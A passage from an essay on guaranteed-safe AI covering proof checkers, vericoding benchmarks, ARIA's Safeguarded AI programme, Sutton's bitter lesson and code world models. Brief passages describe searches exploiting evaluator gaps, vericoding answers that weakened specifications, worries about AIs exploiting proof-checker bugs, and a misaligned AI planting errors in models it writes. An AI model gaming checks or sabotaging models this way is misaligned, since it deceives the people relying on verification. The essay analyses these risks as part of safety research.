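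This is good evidence for proof checkers, since they catch mistakes such as a wrong sign that tired readers overlook. It is weaker evidence about the 45% as a whole. The model may have formalised the easier papers, which would have contained fewer mistakes anyway, and the Lean code doesn't always cover a paper's main theorem. Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

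The proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI both released on November 23, also come with Lean versions. The problem concerns two numbers that can be computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n table, each is a sum of n! products. The minus signs in the determinant make a shortcut possible, so the number of additions and multiplications needed grows only as a fixed power of n. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that the permanent has no such shortcut.

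Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least e^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for large n, where c is a positive constant. OpenAI's proof gives a bound of the same form, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed any fixed power of n, because nᵏ equals e^(k log n), and both (log n)^(4/3) and (log n)^(5/4) eventually outgrow any fixed multiple of log n.

Aaronson (2026) gave a rough outline of both arguments within a day in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. They begin with an intricate way of shortening computations and end with diagonalisation, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. An expert who can already name the main steps has made some progress towards reading the proof.

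Other proofs will take people longer to understand. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which implies very precise estimates of how many primes there are up to a given number. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct its ideas.

The October manuscripts included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, the claim that certain optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that hardly any human seemed to have understood any of the new proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found the paper almost impossible to read without help from AI and called its central construction "alien craziness".

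People can also take a machine's idea and make it readable. On the same day as the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a solution to a decades-old open problem: how to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point of a network, in time proportional to the network's size. They credit the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and they then verified the argument and simplified it for human readers. At the company Axiom, an AI writes a proof in Lean, a separate checker confirms every step, and mathematicians then add an explanation, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). In both cases people produced the readable version afterward, so an increase in checked proofs doesn't by itself mean that people understand more of them.

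A proof that nobody has read is only as trustworthy as the program that checked it, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs in Lean's kernel and its alternatives. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an AI agent try this unless asked to.

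The remedy was to prove the checker correct as well. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote a new kernel called con-leche and proved that whatever it accepts is consistent, assuming ordinary set theory is. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds. Lean now comes with several independent kernels, and one command runs a proof through all of them. Mathematicians who wanted to check the Riemann proof used con-leche.

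The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so the two are not fully independent. Bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still affect it. To reduce that risk, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into a second programming language and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. Checking also takes computing power, and de Moura says that the outside kernels can't yet handle the largest projects, one of which exceeds 50 million lines.

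### Verified code

Proof checkers work on programs as well as theorems. The statement describes what the program must do, and the proof establishes that it does. Until recently, these proofs took so much work that hardly anybody wrote them. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, cites seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its engineers spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the program, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of code. Langley argues that once the statement is right, it hardly matters what the proof looks like, as long as there is one. Language models can therefore write the proofs.

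*Vericoding* means giving an AI a formal specification and having it write both a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus (for programs in Rust) and Lean, three languages designed for verification. They tested nine language models on the 10,868 that passed quality checks.

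One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification requires that if both inputs contain only 0s and 1s, the output does too, and that its value equals the sum of the inputs' values. It doesn't include a method for carrying digits. The model fills in the program and the proof, and the verification software either accepts them or returns error messages. For most tasks the model gets five attempts.

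| Language | Tasks solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% |
| Verus/Rust | 44% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% |

Tegmark, a co-author, gave the figures in the middle column in the 2025 talk. A task counts as solved if any of the nine models solved it, so the figures are higher than any single model achieved. Tegmark also cites a rise from 68% to 96% in a year for an easier task, in which the program already exists and the AI only has to help verify it. The 96% is likewise the combined result of all the later models, while the 68% is from the best single model of 2024. The best single model in 2025 reached 89%, which is still a large gain.

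Dafny and Verus have automated solvers that fill in routine steps of a proof, while in Lean the model has to write more of the proof itself. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models' Lean training data was mostly mathematics rather than programs.

The nine models date from 2025, and typical solutions ran to fewer than 100 lines, so the table no longer describes what AI can do. Con-leche and the Lean version of zlib are far larger verified programs. But both projects had an expert in charge, and we can't work out a success rate from individual successes.

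Verified programs also show that a result's grade depends on the question being asked. For zlib, correct decompression is machine-checkable, but speed is test-only. A program can also meet a specification that isn't quite what people wanted. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, they found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original task.

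### A cheap and exact test

Almost every success so far has depended on a test that takes little compute and gives an exact answer. For example, AlphaEvolve's evaluator counts the points in a set, and Lean accepts or rejects a proof. The test guides the search through thousands or millions of attempts with no human present, and people then use it to decide whether to accept the result.

An exact test matters more as computation grows, because a stronger search is also better at finding the test's flaws. Georgiev and colleagues found that when a function had to be positive everywhere but AlphaEvolve's evaluator checked it only at selected points, the search could exploit the places in between. The vericoding researchers had to screen for answers that assumed a falsehood, from which anything follows, or that replaced the specification with one that is trivially true. They could block such tricks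 because a formal language allows a limited number of them. With a looser test, more computation may make the search better at cheating without improving the results.

The case of CORELS is closer to that of a world model. CORELS counts the errors a rule list makes on past records and proves that no other list of its kind does better on them. The proof does not cover the next person arrested, or a county where the police behave differently.

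A world model has the same weakness. No proof checker can confirm that water leaves a tank according to Torricelli's law. People have to measure it, and measurements can refute a model but can't prove that it holds in situations nobody has recorded. Researchers score code world models, which are written as programs, against recorded observations, and this takes little computation. But the observations that matter most for safety are often missing, because they would come from accidents.

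The evidence from mathematics and software is therefore strongest for the verifier, the GS AI component whose output people least need to read. It is much weaker for the world model, which people need to read and which has no exact test. Developers could create an exact test by scoring candidate models against a simulator, but it would measure only agreement with the simulator, which is itself a world model.

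## Is guaranteed-safe AI a return to hand-coded knowledge?

The definition of GS AI leaves open who writes the world model, so it doesn't require a return to hand-coded knowledge. But Dalrymple and colleagues rate some hand-written parts above machine-written ones. In a £59 million British programme built on the same ideas, people are still designing the language that machines are supposed to write in.

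### The objection and two replies

Critics who see GS AI as hand-coding think the plan is to manually build a readable world model that predicts about as well as the AI it is meant to keep safe. They think this would be unworkable even with vast amounts of AI labour.

The last part of the objection goes beyond the bitter lesson. Sutton's four-step pattern is about people building their own knowledge into systems. If the plan would fail even with machines writing the model, the problem is whether any readable model can be good enough. This part of the objection is therefore about the gap G, which changing the model's author wouldn't make smaller.

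"Manually" is also ambiguous. It can mean that people write the world model, or that a person or an AI writes it in an explicit language instead of training a network to make the predictions. Only the first is hand-built in Sutton's sense. Some defenders of GS AI use the word in the second sense, describing people and language models building a world model "manually" together.

Defenders reply, first, that GS AI doesn't depend on a manual model in either sense. Developers could train a black box to predict the few quantities that the safety specification mentions, though people would then have less reason to trust the predictions. The model also doesn't have to know everything the AI knows, only what matters for the specification and for the outputs that the AI might produce. (How well it has to predict this is a separate problem.)

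Defenders also reply that the bitter lesson counts against hard-coded heuristics and in favour of anything that improves with more parallel computation, such as learning and search. In their view, it does not doom symbolic approaches, which work with explicit statements and rules, though people often read it that way. An AI that drafts a formal model is a product of learning and search, so using one applies the lesson. This fits the first reading of Sutton's conclusion, that the lesson restricts who does the work, not what form the result takes.

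But defenders usually add a condition that weakens this reply. They don't want to automate the modelling completely, because an AI could make mistakes or, if misaligned, plant errors on purpose. They would rather have narrow AI systems help human experts write the models, and they want people to be able to audit every part. If the AI only helps, the experts still write the models, and the bitter lesson still applies to much of what they write. If the AI writes nearly everything, the reply succeeds, but the experts have far more to audit, and auditing may become a bottleneck.

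### Who writes and who checks at each level

The 2024 paper supports the defenders on the definition, but is less clearly on their side about what is best. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of making each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. World models have six levels:

| Level | World model | Who writes it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | Nobody | Nobody |
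| 1 | A black-box simulator | A machine, by training | People can only test it |
| 2 | A learned system that proposes cause-and-effect models and gives each a probability | A machine, by training | People test whether it takes models from the scientific literature seriously enough |
| 3 | One or more cause-and-effect models with probabilities | People or machines | Human experts, in full |
| 4 | A simplification that provably leaves out nothing the laws of physics allow | People or machines | A proof checker |
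| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nobody | Nobody |

No level requires people to write the world model. Level 5, the highest, has no world model, and some guarantees don't need one. For instance, the theorem that decompressing zlib's output returns the original data concerns only the program.

The text around the levels favours hand-written models more than the levels themselves do. Dalrymple and colleagues write that manual modelling probably gives the best understanding of a model's assumptions and of where it applies, and they place manual models on level 4 or 5. Their examples include aeroplane controllers, self-driving cars, and simulators of epidemics and particle physics. That placement seems too high for some of these. Level 4 requires a proof that connects the model to the laws of physics, and epidemic simulators aren't derived from those laws. A hand-written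 epidemic simulator seems to belong on level 3 at best, alongside machine-written models that experts have audited.

Dalrymple and colleagues bring in machine learning where manual modelling may fail, as when an AI deals directly with human users, the world economy or a fragile ecosystem. Sutton instead advises starting with learning and building in as little as possible. In practice the difference may be small, because GS AI is mainly for highly autonomous, general systems, which are the most likely to deal with people and economies. So although Dalrymple and colleagues' ideal is often a hand-written model, they expect machine-made models for the hardest cases.

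The paper describes two main ways to get a world model. In the first, language models write it as a probabilistic program, which contains random choices and so yields probabilities instead of a single prediction. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this scalable because the AI does most of the modeling work. They place the result at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it.

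The second way is to infer from data how probable each of many theories is. Exact inference takes far too much computation, but a neural network can approximate the answer, and the approximation should improve as the network grows or trains for longer. Another method draws random samples of theories and gets closer to the right probabilities as it draws more. Both are general methods that become more accurate with more computation, the kind the bitter lesson recommends.

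One system can combine several levels. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, the developers would train some parts of the world model on data and have experts write others. The part describing the car's sensors could meet the level 5 standard, but the part describing pedestrians' behaviour could not.

Specifications have eight levels, and here the preference for hand-writing is easier to see:

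| Level | Safety specification | Who writes it | What people can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system | Nobody | The system's behaviour |
| 2 | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | Not stated | The text, but not the interpretation |
| 3 | Formal statements of limited properties | People | Everything |
| 4 | Logic at the top, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Not stated for the logic; training produces the networks | The logic, but not the networks |
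| 5 | Formal statements put together from smaller parts | Machines | Every part, and people audit them all |
| 6 | Formal statements of comprehensive properties | People | Everything |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in every context | Not stated | Not stated |

The ranking places comprehensive specifications written by people (level 6) above specifications that machines write and people audit (level 5). This looks like the favouritism that Sutton warns about, but the ranking can't show whether hand-writing is better, because level 6 also requires the specification to cover comprehensive safety properties. The extra safety could come entirely from that wider coverage, and the ranking has no separate level for comprehensive specifications that machines write and people audit.

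The ranking also leaves out the effort each approach takes. It orders approaches by the safety they would provide if they succeeded, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe level 6 as taking substantial effort. They present the approaches as a portfolio, not as a ladder to climb. Climbing it would end with people writing the hardest specifications by hand, and the bitter lesson would count heavily against that. Dalrymple and colleagues expect progress in AI to make good specifications easier to create, since AI systems can suggest specifications and find cases where two candidates conflict.

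Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on eleven levels, from 0 to 10, and only the top three provide strong guarantees. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Level 10 also requires that people can read and check the proof themselves. In a footnote, they waive this requirement for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the checker. They don't exempt world models, which people should ideally be able to understand.

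### What people design, machines produce and people check

The label "hand-coded" fits some parts of GS AI much better than others. The table below draws on the 2024 paper and the British programme's plans, and describes the case where machines do as much of the writing as those plans allow.

| Part | What people design | What machines produce | What people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling language | Its grammar and the meaning of every expression | Possibly extensions, later | The definition of the language |
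| World model | Its purpose and scope, and some simple or well-understood parts | Drafts, based on scientific papers, measurements and data | The whole model |
| Safety specification | The aims, and often the first formal version | Suggestions and counterexamples, or at level 5 all the parts | The whole specification |
| Proof | Nothing | All of it | Nothing, if the proof is formal |
| Proof checker | A small program | Possibly a second checker, with a proof that it is correct | The program and its logical rules |
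| Acceptable risk | The limit itself, ideally through collective deliberation | At most, calculations that inform the choice | The limit and how people agreed on it |

People decide how much risk is acceptable, however advanced their technology, and they should. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to express risk criteria that a society has chosen collectively. More computation can help predict how many accidents a rule would allow, but it can't determine how many are tolerable. The bitter lesson is about methods for achieving a goal, so it is not an objection to people choosing the goal, as AlphaZero's designers did when they chose winning at chess.

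By contrast, people neither write nor read the proof. The proof checker is hand-built, but like the rules of chess it is small and complete. The accusation of hand-coding could therefore apply only to the world model, the specification and the modelling language.

### A British programme changes course

The Safeguarded AI programme is the closest thing to a practical test. It belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. The programme began in mid-2024, with David Dalrymple as its first director, and is due to end in late 2027.

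*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's first thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the consequences of another AI's actions and let it operate only within agreed limits. The work had three parts: creating a language and software for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs; training specialised AI systems to use these tools; and applying the results in areas such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials.

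The machine-learning part had four aims. It would adapt existing general models so that they could:

- help experts to turn papers, spreadsheets, engineering drawings and measurements into formal models;
- reason consistently about what those models contain;
- establish that a plan meets the specification, or estimate how likely it is to fail;
- train controllers that are easy to verify, each with a more cautious backup to take over when verification fails.

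The programme therefore relied on learning from the start. Its plan for world models covered levels 2 to 4 of the 2024 paper, with AI "copilots" working under the supervision of human experts. Dalrymple did not assume that guaranteed systems would be as valuable as unrestricted AI. He argued that the major players could rationally agree to use only guaranteed systems if the necessary research took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5% of unrestricted AI's potential value along the way. The programme's own demonstration, though, was supposed to beat existing operations in at least one narrow area.

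In 2025 the agency invited applications for the main phase of the machine-learning work. ARIA (2025) set a deadline of October 1 and expected the winning team to work from the beginning of 2026 until the programme ended, but the work never started. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), an interview published on November 28, Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable, because he expected general models to acquire many of the same abilities soon "by default". He already thought he would probably choose none of the applicants, and when a colleague asked why they didn't just stop the selection, he quickly agreed.

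This is an example of the bitter lesson within GS AI. The programme had planned to build specialised systems, but its leaders concluded that general ones would overtake them before the programme ended. They cancelled the specialised part before its progress could level off, and the £18 million set aside for it went to the language and software.

Their forecast has held up well for proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its general model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Claude's verified proof checker, con-leche, is further evidence. But code and proofs have an exact test, so these successes are much weaker evidence that general models can write a trustworthy model of a power grid. Nobody ran the specialised track,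 so there is nothing to compare the general models' results with.

The programme then turned away from the physical systems that would have supplied such evidence. According to its web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA dropped its planned second round of funding for "cyber-physical" applications, in which software controls physical equipment, and made cybersecurity the main focus. The programme had originally aimed to show a safer way to deploy powerful AI than offering it to everyone through a chat interface. That aim assumed that developers might withhold the most dangerous models, an assumption ARIA now considers false.

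In the new round, ARIA is offering £20 million, about £2.5 to £3.5 million for each of three to six teams. They will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, and other teams will then attack it. This will be a serious test of AI-written proofs but less of a test of world models, because software needs a much simpler world model than a power grid does. A firewall's model has to cover what an attacker can send and perhaps how the hardware behaves, but not the weather or what millions of customers will do.

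The physical applications that did begin involved a lot of modelling by hand. For a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, a team from the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of the supply chains. People built the expert systems of the 1980s in a similar way, by interviewing experts and formalising what they knew. Those systems used hand-written rules to answer questions in fields such as medicine. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Dalrymple had asked the early teams, in his first thesis, to draft models by hand until the better tools were ready. But the programme's early supply-chain models are still poor evidence that machines can take over the modelling.

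### Is a shared modelling language built-in knowledge?

After the cancellation, the programme's largest remaining bet was on a modelling language that people design. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. People already use many specialised modelling languages, such as differential equations for continuous change and Petri nets for processes that run at the same time. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, Ammann warns that hard-coding any one of them would limit what people could model later. She proposes a common substrate, one underlying language in which people and AI systems can define all the others and combine them.

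Dalrymple had already defended this idea with a quotation from Sutton. He reasoned that people must be able to understand the modelling language, because teams of people must audit the models, but that they can't hard-code it in the way the pioneers of AI imagined. He therefore wanted to build in only a *meta-ontology*, which is a framework for writing models and *ontologies*. An ontology is a list of the kinds of things in the world and how they can be related. Differential equations are a meta-ontology. The equation for the water tank contains a claim about water, but the notation x′ for a rate of change contains none and works equally well for a disease or a bank balance.

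The substrate is supposed to be extremely general in three respects.

The first is what states a system can have. Chess has finitely many positions, but the level in a tank can be any number within a range, and describing the shape of a wave exactly takes infinitely many numbers. Ammann wants to allow all of these. The only restriction is a mild technical condition, σ-compactness, which requires that a sequence of compact pieces can cover the whole space of states. Ordinary three-dimensional space meets this condition because ever larger solid balls eventually reach every point.

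The second is how the system changes and what people know about it. The tank's equation determines its future exactly. A pump that fails once in a thousand uses requires probabilities. If people know only that a valve closes within two seconds, the model should allow every delay up to two seconds without assigning probabilities to them. The substrate has to be able to combine both kinds of uncertainty in one model.

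The third is how models fit together. Dalrymple's example is that a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity, so a model of the epidemic and a model of the grid should be able to exchange information even if different teams wrote them in different languages. Ammann is betting that category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the connections between them, makes this possible. She points out that electronic circuits, Petri nets and many other kinds of model are all diagrams in the category-theoretic sense.

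The passage Dalrymple quotes from Sutton doesn't settle whether a meta-ontology is the sort of thing Sutton wants left out. Sutton recommends building in only "meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", by which he means procedures such as search and learning. A meta-ontology is not such a procedure, because a language can at most hold what a search has found. The quotation also omits Sutton's list of things to leave out, which includes objects and multiple agents. Those are the examples that would test the meta-ontology, because a language for joining separate systems assumes that the world divides usefully into separate systems.

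A better defence is that search always needs a language to search in, and people designed all the ones in use. FunSearch looked for programs in Python and AlphaProof looked for proofs in Lean, but nobody thinks this made their results hand-built. Ammann compares the substrate to the relational model, a way of organising data in tables that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, and to SQL, the database language that grew out of it. Codd's design has remained useful while computers became vastly more powerful, because it works whatever the tables contain. But the relational model is one of the great successes in computing, and many other grand designs for a universal language failed.

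The harm that a poorly chosen language could do also has a mathematical limit. Suppose that a language can express every computer program. Any model written in another language can then be translated into this general language by adding a translator, whose length is the same for every model. The model's shortest version is therefore longer in the general language by at most the translator's length. The general language can thus express any computable model. But the translator may be long, and people can check only short texts, so an awkward language could make many otherwise readable models unreadable. The choice of language therefore has little effect on B, the best possible performance, but may have a large effect on E, the best that people can check.

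AI systems also need to use the language well. Bursuc and colleagues suspected that a lack of relevant training data limited models' performance in Lean, and a new language starts with none. The lack of data should matter less as AI systems get better at learning a language from its definition, and the programme can also use AI to produce examples.

Consistency is a more awkward problem. Dalrymple stopped the machine-learning work because he expected general models to have the necessary abilities soon by default. If they can also write good formal models in Python or Lean, or design their own modelling languages, the same argument counts against paying people to design a modelling language now. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are supposed to produce a dissertation-length definition for use by teams of people "and, later, AI systems". That is a lot of work to do by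 hand when the programme expects AI agents to become the main users.

One answer is that people have to trust the language even if they trust nothing else. A mistake in the meaning of an expression would affect every model that contains it, and an AI might design a language that suits the AI better than the people who audit its work. This is a good reason for people to understand the language and make the final decisions about it, but a weaker reason for them to invent it, since people can check a language they didn't design, as Lean users do. ARIA also wants AI systems to be able to extend the toolkit, so the division of labour may change.

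On balance, the substrate is hand-built but contains little knowledge of any particular domain. It resembles convolution in computer vision, where people supplied a structural assumption and the model learned the rest. Sutton's essay treats convolution as acceptable. The substrate could still prove to be wasted effort if general models make it unnecessary, but it is unlikely to hold them back, because nobody has to use it.

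### Do language models count as learning?

A world model written by a language model can still be hand-built indirectly, because language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. If one writes down Torricelli's law, it probably learned the law from a textbook, so the world model of the tank still contains what people discovered. This is a problem for the reply to the hand-coding objection, which assumes that such a world model comes from learning and search.

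Sutton himself has mixed feelings about this. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that people use the essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton agreed that these models use massive computation, but called them "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to do much better in the end, which would make language models another example of the losing side in the bitter lesson. Patel suggested that language models could be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton answered that starting with human knowledge is always possible in principle but has always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because researchers get locked into it.

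Sutton also doubts that language models have world models. In his view, they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and their training gives them no feedback on what was right. Patel disagreed and called them the best world models anyone had made so far. The dispute matters less for GS AI because the world model would be the program the language model writes, not the language model itself. People can compare that program's predictions with measurements, which Sutton says is what a model of the world needs: "you predict and then you see what happens". If the language model revises its program after each wrong prediction, the whole process learns from events in the world, even though the first draft came from books.

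The interview also shows that Sutton does not object to world models in general. He describes an agent with four parts: a policy for choosing actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a way of perceiving its situation, and a model that predicts the results of its actions. The agent learns this model by acting and observing what happens. So step 2 of the objection to GS AI, that it needs an explicit world model, also applies to Sutton's own design, except for the word "explicit".

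GS AI does conflict with Sutton's view of when learning should happen. Sutton believes that the world is too big for anyone to put everything into an agent in advance, so the agent has to keep learning about the particular people and places it deals with. A guarantee applies to one fixed version of the world model. If the model changes every day, the verifier and the people who audit the model have to repeat their work every day. Small changes may take little work to check, but GS AI can't simply let the model change with experience as Sutton's agent would.

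Sutton makes an exception for proofs. He told Patel that mathematics differs from the physical world because it is "more computational", like ordinary planning, and that a system can really have the goal of finding a proof. A proof checker supplies the standard of right and wrong that he thinks language models lack. Dalrymple expects AI companies to use ARIA's tools in this way, as a source of training tasks. A checker makes it harder for a model to earn rewards by cheating. Proof-writing systems trained with a checker learn from experience in something close to Sutton's sense, however much human text they started with.

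Patel also asked about a future that resembles GS AI, in which millions of AIs do research and their number grows with the available computation. He suggested that it might then make sense for them to craft specialised solutions by hand, as human researchers once did. Machine-written world models would be an example. Sutton was sceptical because AlphaZero had improved on its predecessor by learning from experience instead of from people, and he saw no reason to bring in the expertise of other agents, even artificial ones. He added that the bitter lesson is only an observation about 70 years of history and needn't apply to the next 70.

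His AlphaZero example concerns an agent that has to win, and another agent's written expertise may well be useless for that. In GS AI, the verifier uses the written model to check what the AI proposes to do. The AI itself can learn from experience and ignore the model entirely.

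## Can a machine write an explicit world model that predicts well?

Machines can write explicit world models that predict almost perfectly, as long as the world is small, its rules are fixed and someone has recorded its state exactly. Many board games meet these conditions. Physical contact between objects is much harder to model, and none of the experiments below involve anything the size of a power grid. Most of these experiments use a *code world model*, a world model written as an executable program, usually by a language model, and tested against recorded observations.

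Meta's Code World Model (CWM) is a language model trained to predict how each line of a Python program will change the program's variables, so it is a neural network that models code rather than a world model written in code. In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) found that CWM correctly predicted the output of 85% of the short programs in one benchmark, whereas running the programs would have given every output exactly. Text strings accounted for 73% of its wrong predictions.

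### Write, replay, repair

The usual method has five steps:

1. Act in the world, at random if necessary, and record each situation, the action and what happened next.
2. Give a language model the record, along with any written rules, and ask for a program that takes a situation and an action and returns the next situation.
3. Replay the record by running the program on every recorded situation and action, and compare its answers with what really happened.
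4. Show the language model any mismatch and ask for a repair. Repeat until everything matches or the budget runs out.
5. Plan by running the program on many possible sequences of actions, then carry out the best one.

As an invented example, take a game in which a counter moves around a grid. Its position is (x, y), and the only actions are "right" and "down". Somebody plays four moves:

| Before | Action | After |
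|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | right | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | right | (2, 0) |
| (2, 0) | right | (2, 0) |
| (2, 0) | down | (2, 1) |

A language model might write this:

```python
def step(x, y, action):
    if action == "right":
        x = x + 1
    if action == "down":
        y = y + 1
    return x, y
```

The replay matches on every move except the third, where the program returns (3, 0) but the counter stayed at (2, 0). To repair the program, the language model changes the line `x = x + 1` to

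```python
        x = min(x + 1, 2)
```

and all four moves now match. The new line treats x = 2 as the right-hand edge of the grid. But a different repair would also have matched:

```python
        if (x, y) != (2, 0):
            x = x + 1
```

This version has no edge, just an obstacle to the right of (2, 0). If the counter, now at (2, 1), moves right, the first program predicts that it will stay where it is, and the second predicts that it will move to (3, 1). If there were a pit at (3, 1), a verifier using the first program could approve a fatal move, even though that program has matched every observation so far. The only way to find out which program is right is to collect more observations.

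*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the main functions a program needs to model a real game. The program has to apply an action, list the legal moves, identify whose turn it is, give the rewards at the end and work out what each player can see. If all of these functions are correct, a standard search program can play the game well without any training.

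### Board games and card games

Two systems from 2024 established the method. WorldCoder keeps a collection of candidate programs and chooses which one to repair next. GIF-MCTS searches over three kinds of edit: writing new code, improving code that runs and fixing code that doesn't. Most early work of this kind dealt with worlds without chance or hidden information.

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and recordings of five plays of it. Gemini wrote a program to predict each step of the game, and the researchers turned every recorded step into a test. When the program failed a test, Gemini received the error and tried again, up to 500 times. The researchers then measured how well the finished program predicted 10,000 steps from other plays of the same game.

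Lehrach and colleagues used ten games, four of which they had invented, so Gemini could not have remembered code for those. In the five games without hidden information, the programs Gemini wrote predicted at least 99.9% of the new steps correctly, after an average of 2 to 17 calls to Gemini. In four of the five games with hidden information, the programs got at least 98% right. The exception was gin rummy, where accuracy was about 75% even after 500 calls. The researchers suspect the cause is the game's scoring, which has several stages that depend on one another.

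A search program then used the code to look ahead, and played against Gemini, which chose its own moves. The search did at least as well as Gemini in nine of the ten games, but many of its wins were forfeits, because Gemini had no list of legal moves and lost whenever it tried an illegal one. Forfeits account for all 200 of the search's wins at backgammon and 189 of 200 in an invented chess variant. The result is more convincing for Connect Four, where the search won all 200 games, only three of them by forfeit.

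A better test of the code is to match a player that searches using the machine-written rules against one that does the same kind of search using the real rules. Lehrach and colleagues write that the two players were about equally good in the games without hidden information. But their detailed results show that in backgammon, the player with the machine-written rules won 8% of games when it went first and 7% when it went second, even though those rules had predicted 99.93% of the test steps correctly. The rare errors may have been in important places, or the problem may have been something the step-by-step tests didn't cover, such as the odds of each dice roll. In gin rummy, the player with the machine-written rules forfeited 94% of its games against the player with the real rules.

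The recordings of card games also showed every player's cards, which a player normally can't see. When the recordings included only one player's view, the programs became worse at working out what might be hidden. In a bargaining game, the share of new situations for which they could reconstruct a possible history fell from 100% to 67%. Most real systems resemble this harder case. For example, nobody records everything that matters about a power grid's customers.

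A language model can also skip the program and predict each next situation directly, but its errors then accumulate. If each step has probability ε of being wrong, the probability that all t steps are right is about (1 − ε)ᵗ. With a 5% error rate, a 20-step prediction has only a 36% chance of being entirely correct. In Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, programs predicted all 24 such sequences exactly, while a language model working step by step predicted none. The test covered only three toy worlds, and the researchers had supplied the rules.

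A program's mistakes are also less random. A wrong rule makes it wrong whenever that rule applies, but it may be perfect otherwise. Schwoebel and colleagues call a program "verified" if it runs and keeps declared conditions true, such as a queue never having a negative length. When a small language model wrote the programs, all of them passed these checks, but none was right in every case.

### Objects that touch

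Robot control is closer to the physical systems for which GS AI needs world models. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai, 2026) compared several code-based methods on four simulated tasks. The VisualPatchWorld system starts with a few templates that people have prepared for the task, such as "the block moves only while something pushes it" or "the block keeps sliding". It uses short experiments to choose the template that fits best, then adjusts that template's constants until its predictions over several steps match the recordings as closely as possible. In the grid game, this would mean preparing an "edge" template and an "obstacle" template, then making the one move that distinguishes them.

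The table gives the percentage of 50 attempts in which a planner reached its goal using each world model:

| World model | Navigation | Reaching with an arm | Pushing a block | Moving a cube | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPatchWorld | 96 | 72 | 22 | 86 | 69.0 |
| POMDP-Coder | 98 | 18 | 0 | 66 | 45.5 |
| WorldCoder | 60 | 6 | 0 | 74 | 35.0 |
| GIF-MCTS | 6 | 20 | 0 | 66 | 23.0 |
| LeWM, a neural network | 87 | 86 | 96 | 74 | 85.8 |
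| The simulator's own physics engine | 100 | 100 | 96 | 94 | 97.5 |

VisualPatchWorld beat the best earlier code-based method, POMDP-Coder, by 23.5 points. But people designed the templates for its programs, and the machine only chose among them and fitted the numbers. No language model wrote the programs. The lead is therefore an example of human knowledge helping in the short term, the second step of Sutton's pattern. Sutton would expect language models that write their own programs to overtake the templates eventually. The earlier methods may be stronger than this result suggests, because Bai adapted them to these tasks and ran them all with the same open-weight language model, which is well behind the best current ones.

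VisualPatchWorld still predicts pushing poorly. In one test episode, the block actually moved a total of 140 units, but VisualPatchWorld predicted 16. Small errors at the moment of contact can make the planner discard a good plan. When the physics engine rechecked the most promising 30% of plans, success at pushing rose from 22% to 96%. Rechecking only some of the plans saves computation, but it requires an existing, accurate physics engine, which is itself a hand-built world model.

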